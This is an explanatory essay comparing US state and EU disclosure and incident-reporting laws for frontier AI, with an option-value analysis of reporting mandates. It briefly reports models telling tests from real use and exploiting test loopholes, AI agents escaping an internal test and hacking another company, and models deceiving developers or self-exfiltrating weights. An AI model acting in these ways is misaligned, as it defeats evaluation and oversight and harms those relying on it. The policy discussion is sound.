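# Disclosure and Incident-Reporting Laws as a First Step in Regulating Frontier AI

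## Why ask AI developers for information before setting safety rules?

Disclosure and incident-reporting laws for frontier AI require the companies that build the most capable AI models to publish how they manage the dangers and to report certain serious incidents to a government authority. The US state laws define "frontier" developers as those that use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model. California enacted the first of these laws in September 2025. New York and Illinois followed with similar ones, and the European Union's AI Act also includes reporting duties. The American laws leave most safety decisions to the developers. Defenders of the laws often describe this as a first stage, arguing that governments know too little to write good safety rules yet and should start by collecting the evidence they need.

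### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review prepared with help from more than 100 experts, describes governments as facing an "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain new abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to interpret. A government that acts early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious, preventable harm. Better testing does not easily solve this problem, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed until after release.

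David Collingridge described a general form of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can yet tell which changes it needs. By the time its effects are clear, people depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Some of the knowledge that legislators lack will come only with time, but some already exists inside AI companies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor commissioned, points out that frontier AI companies hold the fullest information about what their models can do and how they might cause harm. A reporting law can move that knowledge from a company to a legislature fairly quickly. It can do less about questions that nobody has answered, though a steady record of accidents would help with those too.

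### Disclosure, incident reports and substantive rules

A disclosure mandate legally requires a developer to tell the public or a government how it assesses and manages risk. For example, California's current law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to post on its website a safety framework, which is its plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its models.

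An incident-reporting mandate requires developers to tell an authority about specified harmful or dangerous events within a set time. Under California's SB 53, a developer normally has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

A substantive rule sets what a developer must or must not do to make a model safe. The best example from California is the Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which never took effect. It would have forbidden a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling mass casualties or comparable damage, even if the developer had fully disclosed the risk.

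SB 53 goes a little beyond disclosure by requiring a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, so the state can enforce commitments the company chose. The legislature said it intended "to create more transparency", but it did not claim that publication makes a model safe. It added that collective safety would depend in part on developers taking due care.

### A reporting law as an option

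An option is a right to do something later without a duty to do it. Suppose a couple find a house they like and pay the owner a small fee to hold it at an agreed price for two months while a surveyor checks the roof. The fee lets them wait for the survey before deciding whether to buy. If the roof is rotten, they can walk away and lose only the fee.

A reporting law might help a legislature learn about the risks of frontier AI before it decides whether to pass stricter rules. Filing reports and publishing a safety plan should cost a developer far less than redesigning a model or withholding it, and the legislature remains free to pass stricter rules later or decide that none are needed. Economists have ways to estimate the value of keeping that choice open while gathering information. But the law would achieve nothing if the reports missed serious problems or legislators ignored them. It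 also would not prevent a disaster from happening while the information was being gathered.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California tried to set safety rules before it adopted a reporting law. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and both houses had passed it by the end of August. The bill would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Before training, the developer would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the means to shut it down completely, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass-casualty weapons. They also included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and crimes by a largely unsupervised model,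 if these caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

The bill would also have required each developer to undergo an independent audit every year from 2026 and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for later violations. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved yearly updates to the law's definition of covered models.

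California considered a bill, SB 1047, that would have gathered information and set safety rules at the same time. Developers would have had to publish their safety protocols and auditors' reports, with redactions.

Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom to oppose the bill and called the concerns behind it "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI's leaders also opposed it. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

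In the veto message, Newsom (2024) argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied stringent standards to even the most basic uses of large models, whether or not they were deployed in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules that rested on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities, and that could keep pace with the technology. He acknowledged the other side of the evidence dilemma, writing that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before it acts, but he chose for the time being to veto the bill and learn more.

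That same month Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, to lead a study. Li had opposed SB 1047. The California Governor's Office, in *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025), described the group's focus as "an empirical, science-based trajectory analysis", which is nearly the same wording Newsom had used in his veto message to describe what was missing.

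The group published its final report on 17 June 2025 and did not support or oppose any particular bill. It summed up its approach as "trust but verify". The state would draw on the expertise of the companies, which know the technology best. To verify, it would rely on published information, outside evaluators, protected whistleblowers and a system for reporting harms that appear after release. Bommasani and colleagues present these measures as ways of generating evidence for better policy later, and the option defence is based on that idea.

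The California Report on Frontier AI Policy does not, however, recommend waiting until harm has occurred. It notes that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without seeing one explode. It also warns that "policy windows do not remain open indefinitely", and gives the early internet as an example. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine and compromised 5 to 10 percent of all computers on the internet within a day. Researchers had already identified the underlying weaknesses. But policymakers kept responding to single incidents as the internet became commercial, and the flaws became too deeply embedded to remove. The Morris case suggests that knowing about incidents does not lead to reform by itself.

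Cigarette companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful, but spent years telling the public that the science was uncertain. Bommasani and colleagues infer from this that transparency alone is not enough and that someone independent has to check companies' claims.

The months between the veto and the report also provided an early example of what disclosure can offer. Bommasani and colleagues found stronger evidence than before that AI models could help novices develop biological weapons, much of it in the companies' own publications. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices do this. Anthropic added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. No California law at the time required either company to publish this information.

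Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law left out the vetoed bill's shutdown requirement, duties before training, yearly audits and 72-hour deadline, and replaced penalties tied to computing costs with a maximum of $1 million per violation. It also left out the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded support from civil society groups, labour, AI safety organisations and one frontier developer, Anthropic. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which both represent technology companies, still opposed the bill.

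SB 53 kept the feature of SB 1047's scope that Newsom had criticized. It singles out models by the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and places its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The legislature acknowledged in the act that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". A crude threshold may matter less when it triggers reports instead of prohibitions. The demand for more evidence seems to have shaped SB 53 more than the complaint about size did.

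The California legislature justified mandatory reporting in SB 53 on the ground that voluntary reporting had been uneven. The major developers already published safety frameworks, but not all of them gave the public consistent or sufficient information. The California Governor's Office notes in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) that the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the act every year, but the department can only recommend. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an earlier draft would have let the Attorney General rewrite the key definitions directly, whereas under the final act any change has to go back through the legislature. SB 1047 was more adaptable in this respect because it provided for yearly regulations.

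### A learning step or a delay

In *Trust but Verify*, a November report from the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) present SB 53 as a way to ease the evidence dilemma by "generating more evidence about AI risks to inform future policies". They call the law "a critical first step" that should not be the last. They add that California still has to build up its capacity to evaluate models and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Singer and Cuéllar both worked on the 2025 study, so the report reflects the views of some of the approach's designers, but the general idea has wider support. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points on which AI researchers worldwide agree, asks policymakers for "transparency and evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" from frontier developers.

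Others think California lost time by starting with SB 53. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from one of its internal tests and hacked another company, Hugging Face. A state official said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Wiener told Mission Local afterwards that the critics of SB 1047 had been wrong. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote that state's AI safety bill, called the veto of SB 1047 a mistake. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode, said that under SB 1047 California could already have been setting up mandatory audits, and a former OpenAI employee estimated that the state had lost roughly two years. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

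Wiener wrote both bills and Encode co-sponsored SB 53, so this disagreement is among people who support regulation. Those who see SB 53 as a learning step compare it with having no law, or with premature rules that would have aged badly, and they expect the evidence it produces to lead to better rules. Others see it as a delay because they compare it with SB 1047, which would have collected much of the same information while its safety rules were already in force. The two sides disagree about whether regulating in stages keeps a government's options open or only delays its decisions.

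## What must developers disclose, to whom and by when?

Four sets of reporting rules cover the developers of the most capable models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

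The three American laws share most of their wording. New York's legislature passed its first version in June 2025, before California acted. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the governor signed that version in December but negotiated a rewrite, which became law on 27 March 2026. The rewrite replaced the original provisions with a text close to California's SB 53. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. The European rules differ more, because they require developers to reduce risks as well as report them.

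### Who has to comply

The state laws apply as soon as a developer starts training a model above the threshold of 10^26 operations, and computing used for later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must still report critical safety incidents and publish a few facts about each model they release, but in New York and Illinois the fines for failing to do so apply only to large developers.

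The EU rules apply to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which roughly means models at the frontier of capability. The AI Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and sets no minimum revenue. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code assumed that the rules would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement in the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the code, they warned that hundreds of models might pass this threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update the threshold.

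### The EU's voluntary code

The European Union's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) requires a provider to evaluate its model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. These duties are binding, but Article 55 leaves out most of the detail. For example, it requires incident reports "without undue delay" but doesn't give a number of days. The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, supplies the detail.

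No company has to sign the Code. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that signatories can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act, and that the Commission will then focus on whether they follow it. A company that does not sign must show compliance another way, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and may face more requests for information and for access to its models. A signatory can withdraw at any time. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, will review the Code at least every two years, so the detailed requirements are easier to revise than the Act itself.

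Euronews (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI. Anthropic also appears on the European Commission's list of signatories. xAI, which develops the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", but it must still comply with the Act.

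### What developers publish

Under the American laws, the main document a large developer must publish is its safety framework, which describes how it handles "catastrophic risk". The laws define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that is already public in much the same form.

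The framework has to cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it responds to incidents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in *SB 53* (2025) that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A developer could apparently satisfy this part of the law by honestly describing a weak approach. The wording of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is slightly more demanding. It requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, whereas SB 53 requires a description of how it "approaches" each one.

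Developers must review their frameworks every year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report contains little more than the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer's report also includes summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

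Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

The EU Code requires signatories to publish less. They must publish summaries of their frameworks and model assessments only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. But the AI Office receives much more information than any American state does.

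### What only governments see

Companies often use a model internally for some time before they release it. Each of the three states therefore requires large developers to send the government summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, but New York and Illinois must approve any change. The duty covers "any assessment" the developer makes, so it does not seem to require a new assessment each quarter. According to the California committee, an earlier version of SB 53 would have made developers' assessments of internal models public.

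Under the EU Code, a signatory gives the AI Office its full safety framework and a "Model Report" on each model by the time the model goes on the market. The report must explain in detail why the signatory considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would fail. It includes the results of the relevant safety tests, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each, and describes how the signatory plans to develop the model over the next six months. A signatory may redact the report only where national security law requires it. It must normally send an update on its most capable models at least every six months.

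The AI Office can check a developer's reasoning against some of the underlying evidence. California's Office of Emergency Services receives only summaries of internal assessments, and for released models it has only the public documents.

### Reportable incidents

The three state laws use the same definition of a critical safety incident, with four categories:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury (the weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its outputs);
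- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The first three categories require actual harm. Only the deception category includes near misses, and it has several conditions of its own. The categories are this narrow partly because of a late change to SB 53. The California committee's list of amendments includes "reducing the scope of certain categories" to incidents that actually result in harm.

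California allows developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. A developer in those two states therefore cannot wait for its internal investigation to finish before reporting. If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

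The reports can be very short. According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, California's form has four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Developers do not have to give the cause or say what they have done in response. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. Members of the public can also report incidents through the same portal, according to *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a page on the law from Cal OES, the state's emergency office.

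The EU Code sets its deadlines by type of harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights or serious harm to health, property or the environment. Each deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough. The Code has no equivalent of the American 24-hour rule.

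The first European report must describe the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's role and the company's response. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. Within 60 days of the resolution, it must file a final report with a root cause analysis and any related near-miss data. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has issued a template for these reports and does not treat filing one as an admission of wrongdoing.

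In the American states, the public cannot obtain incident reports through freedom-of-information requests. California's emergency office must give the Legislature and the governor an "anonymized and aggregated" summary every year from 1 January 2027. New York's annual reports start in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029, and both must include any recommended changes to the law. Because there are so few frontier developers, a summary that protects each company's identity may have to leave out much of what happened. California's emergency office or Attorney General may also choose to send individual reports to the Legislature, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security.

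### Whistleblowers

Whistleblowers can tell a government about problems that a company has failed to report. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people within the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Other employees do not get these protections, and a late amendment removed contractors.

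Illinois has similar rules. New York's amended act has no whistleblower section, although other employment laws still apply. In Europe, the Code's drafters considered the existing protections incomplete and asked the AI Office to open a dedicated reporting channel. The Commission has since introduced one, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

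### Penalties and powers

New York and Illinois match California's maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation but raise the maximum to $3 million for each later one. These are small sums for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the threat to their reputations may matter more.

In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will be partly responsible for enforcement. Large developers will fund the office, which can write regulations and may consider requiring developers to report or publish more information, including after an incident. It could therefore address some gaps in the law without waiting for the legislature, as long as the new rules concern information.

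The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and restrict a model's availability. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the limit would be $600 million. The EU has postponed some of the AI Act's rules on high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), but enforcement against providers of general-purpose models went ahead.

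### Duties that go beyond disclosure

Frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and incident reports are forms of disclosure. New York and Illinois also bar a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state unless it files a statement of its names, addresses, main owners and contacts and pays its share of the administrative costs. This requirement resembles a licence, but neither act lets the state reject a filing because a model is dangerous.

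All three American laws require a large developer to follow its own framework. But the developer can replace a safeguard with a weaker one if it publishes the change and explains why.

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* says neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's disclosure rules and the developer's own framework, but does not have to decide whether the framework is adequate or the model is safe. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have access to unredacted documents, and the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted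 copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

Article 55 sets substantive rules by requiring providers to mitigate systemic risks and secure their models. The Code goes further and requires signatories to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must add safeguards and reassess the model, and withhold or recall it if necessary. This requirement is the closest equivalent in the four regimes to SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. Developers write their own criteria for acceptable risk but must justify them to a regulator that can order changes. The EU is therefore collecting information while some safety rules already apply, so the argument for gathering evidence before making such rules fits the American laws better.

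The main provisions compare as follows:

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: Article 55 and the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| **Published** | Safety framework; transparency report for each model | Same as California | Same as California, plus audit summary and redacted audit report | Summaries of framework and Model Reports, where needed to assess or mitigate risk |
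| **Confidential to government** | Incident reports; summaries of internal-use risk | Same as California | Same as California | Full framework; Model Reports; incident reports |
| **Reportable events** | Four categories, three of which require harm | Same as California | Same as California | Infrastructure disruption; serious cybersecurity breach; death; other serious harm; breach of fundamental-rights law |
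| **Deadlines** | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life or of serious injury | 72 hours; same 24-hour rule | 72 hours; same 24-hour rule | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the event |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Main duties to act** | Follow own framework; protect whistleblowers | Follow own framework | Follow own framework; protect whistleblowers; yearly audit | Evaluate models; mitigate systemic risks; secure models |
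| **Start** | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

### A theft of model weights under the four regimes

Suppose that in March 2028, when all of these provisions should be in force, a hacker copies the weights of a large developer's newest model. The hacker can now run the model without the developer's monitoring and try to train away its safeguards, but nobody has been hurt so far.

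In California the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident. The category for stolen weights requires death or bodily injury. The weights might be worth more than $1 billion, but a catastrophic risk has to involve the model doing something dangerous, and here a person copied it. The deception category does not apply for the same reason. The 24-hour rule does not require a report either, because it covers only events that count as critical safety incidents. If the model had deceived its developer and copied its own weights out of the company, the developer might well have to file a report.

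New York and Illinois would reach the same result despite their shorter deadlines, because they use the same definition. New York's office might already have used its regulatory power to ask for reports of such thefts. In Illinois, the next audit might reveal that the company had not followed the security practices in its framework, but the audit could come months after the theft, and the company could redact the details. In California or Illinois, an employee with safety responsibilities could alert the Attorney General if the theft created a specific and substantial danger or involved a breach of the law.

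In the EU, a developer that had signed the Code would have to report the theft within five days of learning of it. The Code lists the "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach, and its definition covers copying by an outsider as well as by the model. The developer would then send updates every four weeks and, eventually, an analysis of the cause. It would also have to consider whether its earlier case for the model's safety still held.

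The obligations of a company that had not signed the Code are less clear. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law, but does not mention cybersecurity breaches. A company such as Meta could argue that a theft of model weights with no further harm falls outside this definition, while the Commission might reply that losing the weights is itself serious harm to property. Even a signatory might try the first argument, because the Code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions, though the Code's explicit reference to stolen weights would count against it. The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents does not settle the question because, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, it covers only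 high-risk AI systems under a different article of the Act.

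## How does a reporting mandate create option value, and how much?

Collecting information before making safety rules is worthwhile if the improvement in later decisions outweighs the burden of collecting it and the delay. Economists writing about forests and wild land in the 1970s worked out how to measure that improvement.

### Quasi-option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the choice between preserving a natural area and developing it. Development, such as flooding a valley to make a reservoir, is irreversible. People may have a fair idea of what the development will earn, but they do not yet know how much they will value the wild land, and they will learn some of this over time. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, examined the same problem using a plan for a ring road that would cut into the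 public forests around Paris.

Analysts usually dealt with the uncertainty by replacing each unknown benefit with its average and then comparing totals. Fisher acknowledges in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) that he did this too. Comparing averages ignores the planner's ability to choose again after learning more, which is lost once the land is developed. The method therefore leads to too much development, even if the planner is indifferent to risk. Arrow and Fisher called the omitted value quasi-option value.

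The numbers below are adapted from an example in *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a forest has an even chance of containing valuable genetic material. Preserving the forest for good is worth 320 if the material is there and 60 if it is not. Clearing the forest immediately is worth 200. Keeping it for now and clearing it later is worth 140 in either case.

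A planner who relies on averages would value permanent preservation at 190, halfway between 320 and 60, and so would clear the forest to get 200. But suppose the planner expects to learn what the forest contains before having to decide. If the forest turns out to be valuable, the planner keeps it and gets 320. Otherwise the planner clears it and gets 140. The average is 230, so waiting is better than clearing the forest now for 200. The quasi-option value is 40, the amount by which learning raises the value of holding off, from 190 to 230.

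Fisher gives the general formula. Let $B_2(0,\theta)$ be the later benefit from land that is still preserved, $B_2(1,\theta)$ the later benefit from developed land, and $\theta$ whatever the planner does not know yet. $E$ stands for an average weighted by probability. Then

$$\text{quasi-option value} = E\big[\max\{B_2(0,\theta),\,B_2(1,\theta)\}\big] - \max\big\{E[B_2(0,\theta)],\,E[B_2(1,\theta)]\big\}$$

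The planner chooses after learning in the first term and before learning in the second. The difference can never be negative, because the planner can always ignore the news and do what seemed best before. It is zero when no possible news would change the decision or when no news is coming. The OECD points out that delay gains nothing in the latter case.

### The option to wait

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a related idea for business investment in a 1994 book. In his earlier article *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck starts from the premise that with most investments, a firm cannot get its money back but can delay while it learns about prices and costs. A chance to invest therefore resembles a financial option, and a firm that invests now gives up the chance to decide later.

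Fisher illustrates this with a factory that a firm can build now or next year. Suppose it costs 1,000 and would earn 120 this year. From next year it will earn either 180 or 60 every year, with equal chances, and the interest rate is 10 percent. Building now is worth 320 on average after subtracting the cost, so it would be justified under a conventional analysis. If the firm waits a year, it will know which earnings to expect and can choose to build only if they are high. That plan is worth about 445 in today's money, even though the firm loses a year's earnings. The option to wait is worth the difference, about 125.

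Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that this option value differs from quasi-option value, although Fisher had argued that the two were equivalent. Quasi-option value measures how much learning adds if the planner has already decided to wait, while Dixit and Pindyck's measure is how much waiting adds if the planner is going to learn. In the forest example, learning adds 40, but waiting adds only 30, because clearing the forest immediately would have yielded 200. If clearing it immediately were worth 250, waiting would be a mistake even though the quasi-option value would still be 40.

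The same confusion can arise in arguments about AI laws. Showing that incident reports will teach legislators a great deal would establish a high quasi-option value, but not that legislators should wait for the reports before making safety rules. Whether they should wait also depends on what they would give up by waiting.

These examples offer only two choices, develop or preserve. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the conclusions need modifying when a planner can develop part of the land. A legislature usually has a similar intermediate choice, since it can pass a mild rule now and a stricter one later.

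### Two kinds of irreversible choice

In the forest example only development is irreversible, but with AI both regulating and failing to regulate can have permanent effects. If a state adopts strict rules, companies cannot recover what they spend redesigning their models, and repealing the rules will not bring back the benefits people missed in the meantime. If the state does nothing, a company may release a dangerous model, and nobody can recall its weights once copies have spread.

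The OECD describes the same conflict in climate policy. Governments that delay cutting emissions avoid spending money they might later regret, but the planet keeps warming while they wait, and some of the damage is permanent. An analysis of waiting has to include both the avoided spending and the damage from warming.

Arrow and Fisher's argument could therefore support two different policies. Defenders of reporting laws treat strict regulation as the commitment to put off. But releasing a powerful model resembles clearing a forest at least as closely as passing a law does, and on that reading the prospect of learning more would be a reason to slow the release of models. Which reading is right depends on facts the theory does not supply: how costly the rules would be, how much harm could occur before they applied, and how easily people could reverse the rules or the harm.

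### Waiting and paying to learn

The planner in the forest example learns simply by letting time pass. A legislature can also learn by waiting to see which accidents become public and what independent researchers discover. A reporting mandate instead makes developers and governments spend money to produce or hand over information that might otherwise stay inside companies.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a company that can deploy an AI system fully, run a small pilot, or wait. Waiting costs nothing, but the company learns nothing about its own operations. A pilot costs money and builds skills that make a later deployment more profitable. It is better than waiting exactly when the expected value of those skills exceeds its cost, so high uncertainty alone does not justify a pilot. Tewari is an investor writing about business decisions, but the comparison also applies to legislatures.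 Uncertainty about AI's dangers is not enough to justify a reporting mandate, because legislators must also learn something useful from it that they would not have learned by waiting.

A mandate should get credit only for information that would not have come out otherwise. Major developers were already publishing safety frameworks before SB 53 required it, and journalists and researchers uncover some incidents on their own. But officials who read reports every week may also become better at judging AI risks, much as a company becomes better at using AI by running a pilot. A count of reports would not measure that possible benefit.

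### A worked example

The value of information is the expected loss from the best choice without a report, minus the expected loss when the decision-maker can use the report. An expected loss is the average loss across the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones for frontier AI.

Suppose a new technology has a 30 percent chance of being dangerous, and if dangerous would cause 100 units of harm without regulation. Strict rules would prevent all the harm but would cost 40 units, whether or not the technology was dangerous. With no further information, the legislature does better by not regulating, because the expected loss is 30 units, compared with a certain loss of 40 if it regulates.

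Now suppose the legislature can require reports before it decides. The reports have an 80 percent chance of containing a warning, or flag, if the technology is dangerous and a 10 percent chance if it is safe.

Among 1,000 such technologies, 300 would be dangerous and 700 safe. The reports would flag 240 of the dangerous ones and 70 of the safe ones, or 310 in total. About 77 percent of the flagged technologies are dangerous, so leaving one alone would cause about 77 units of harm on average, and regulating it for 40 is worthwhile. Only 60 of the 690 unflagged technologies, or about 9 percent, are dangerous, so the legislature should leave the unflagged ones alone.

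Regulating the 310 flagged technologies costs 12,400 units, and the 60 dangerous ones the reports missed cause 6,000 units of harm. The total is 18,400, or 18.4 per technology, compared with 30 without the reports. The information is worth the difference, 11.6 per technology. Since the legislature would otherwise have held off, this is also the quasi-option value.

A perfect report would flag every dangerous technology and no safe ones. The expected loss would then be 12, and the information would be worth 18. The imperfect reports in the example are worth 11.6, almost two-thirds as much. The mandate would therefore be worth having if its total cost to companies and the government were less than 11.6, or 29 percent of the cost of strict rules.

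### What happens when the assumptions change

First, suppose the reports contain flags for only 20 percent of dangerous technologies and 1 percent of safe ones. A flag is now more reliable, since about 90 percent of flagged technologies are dangerous. But the legislature misses four out of five dangerous ones, and the value of the information falls to about 3.3. A narrow definition of a reportable incident, like the one in the state laws, could have this effect.

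In this case, the legislature would learn very little if developers raised no flag for a year, and it would be mistaken to take that as good news. In the original example, the absence of a flag cuts the chance of danger from 30 percent to 9 percent. With the narrower reports, the chance falls only to about 26 percent.

With the original reports, if legislators act on only half the flags, chosen at random, the information is worth half as much, or 5.8. The loss would be smaller if they tended to act on the most serious warnings and larger if industry pressure was strongest in those cases. How often real legislatures respond to such reports has to be estimated from evidence, and it affects the value of a mandate as much as the quality of the reports does.

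Delay has an even larger effect. If half the harm occurs before the rules take effect, regulating a flagged technology prevents only about 39 units of harm on average but still costs 40, so acting on a flag is no longer worthwhile and the information has no value. The value falls steadily as more of the harm occurs before the rules take effect, dropping to 5.6 when the share is a quarter and to zero when it is about 48 percent. This calculation assumes that late rules cost as much as early ones. If they cost less because they apply for a shorter time, acting on a flag could still be worthwhile.

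The mandate is also worth less if some warnings would have appeared without it. Suppose voluntary disclosures and news reports would already flag half the dangerous technologies and 10 percent of the safe ones. The expected loss without the mandate would then be 23.8, and the mandate would reduce it by only 5.4 by raising the detection rate from 50 to 80 percent.

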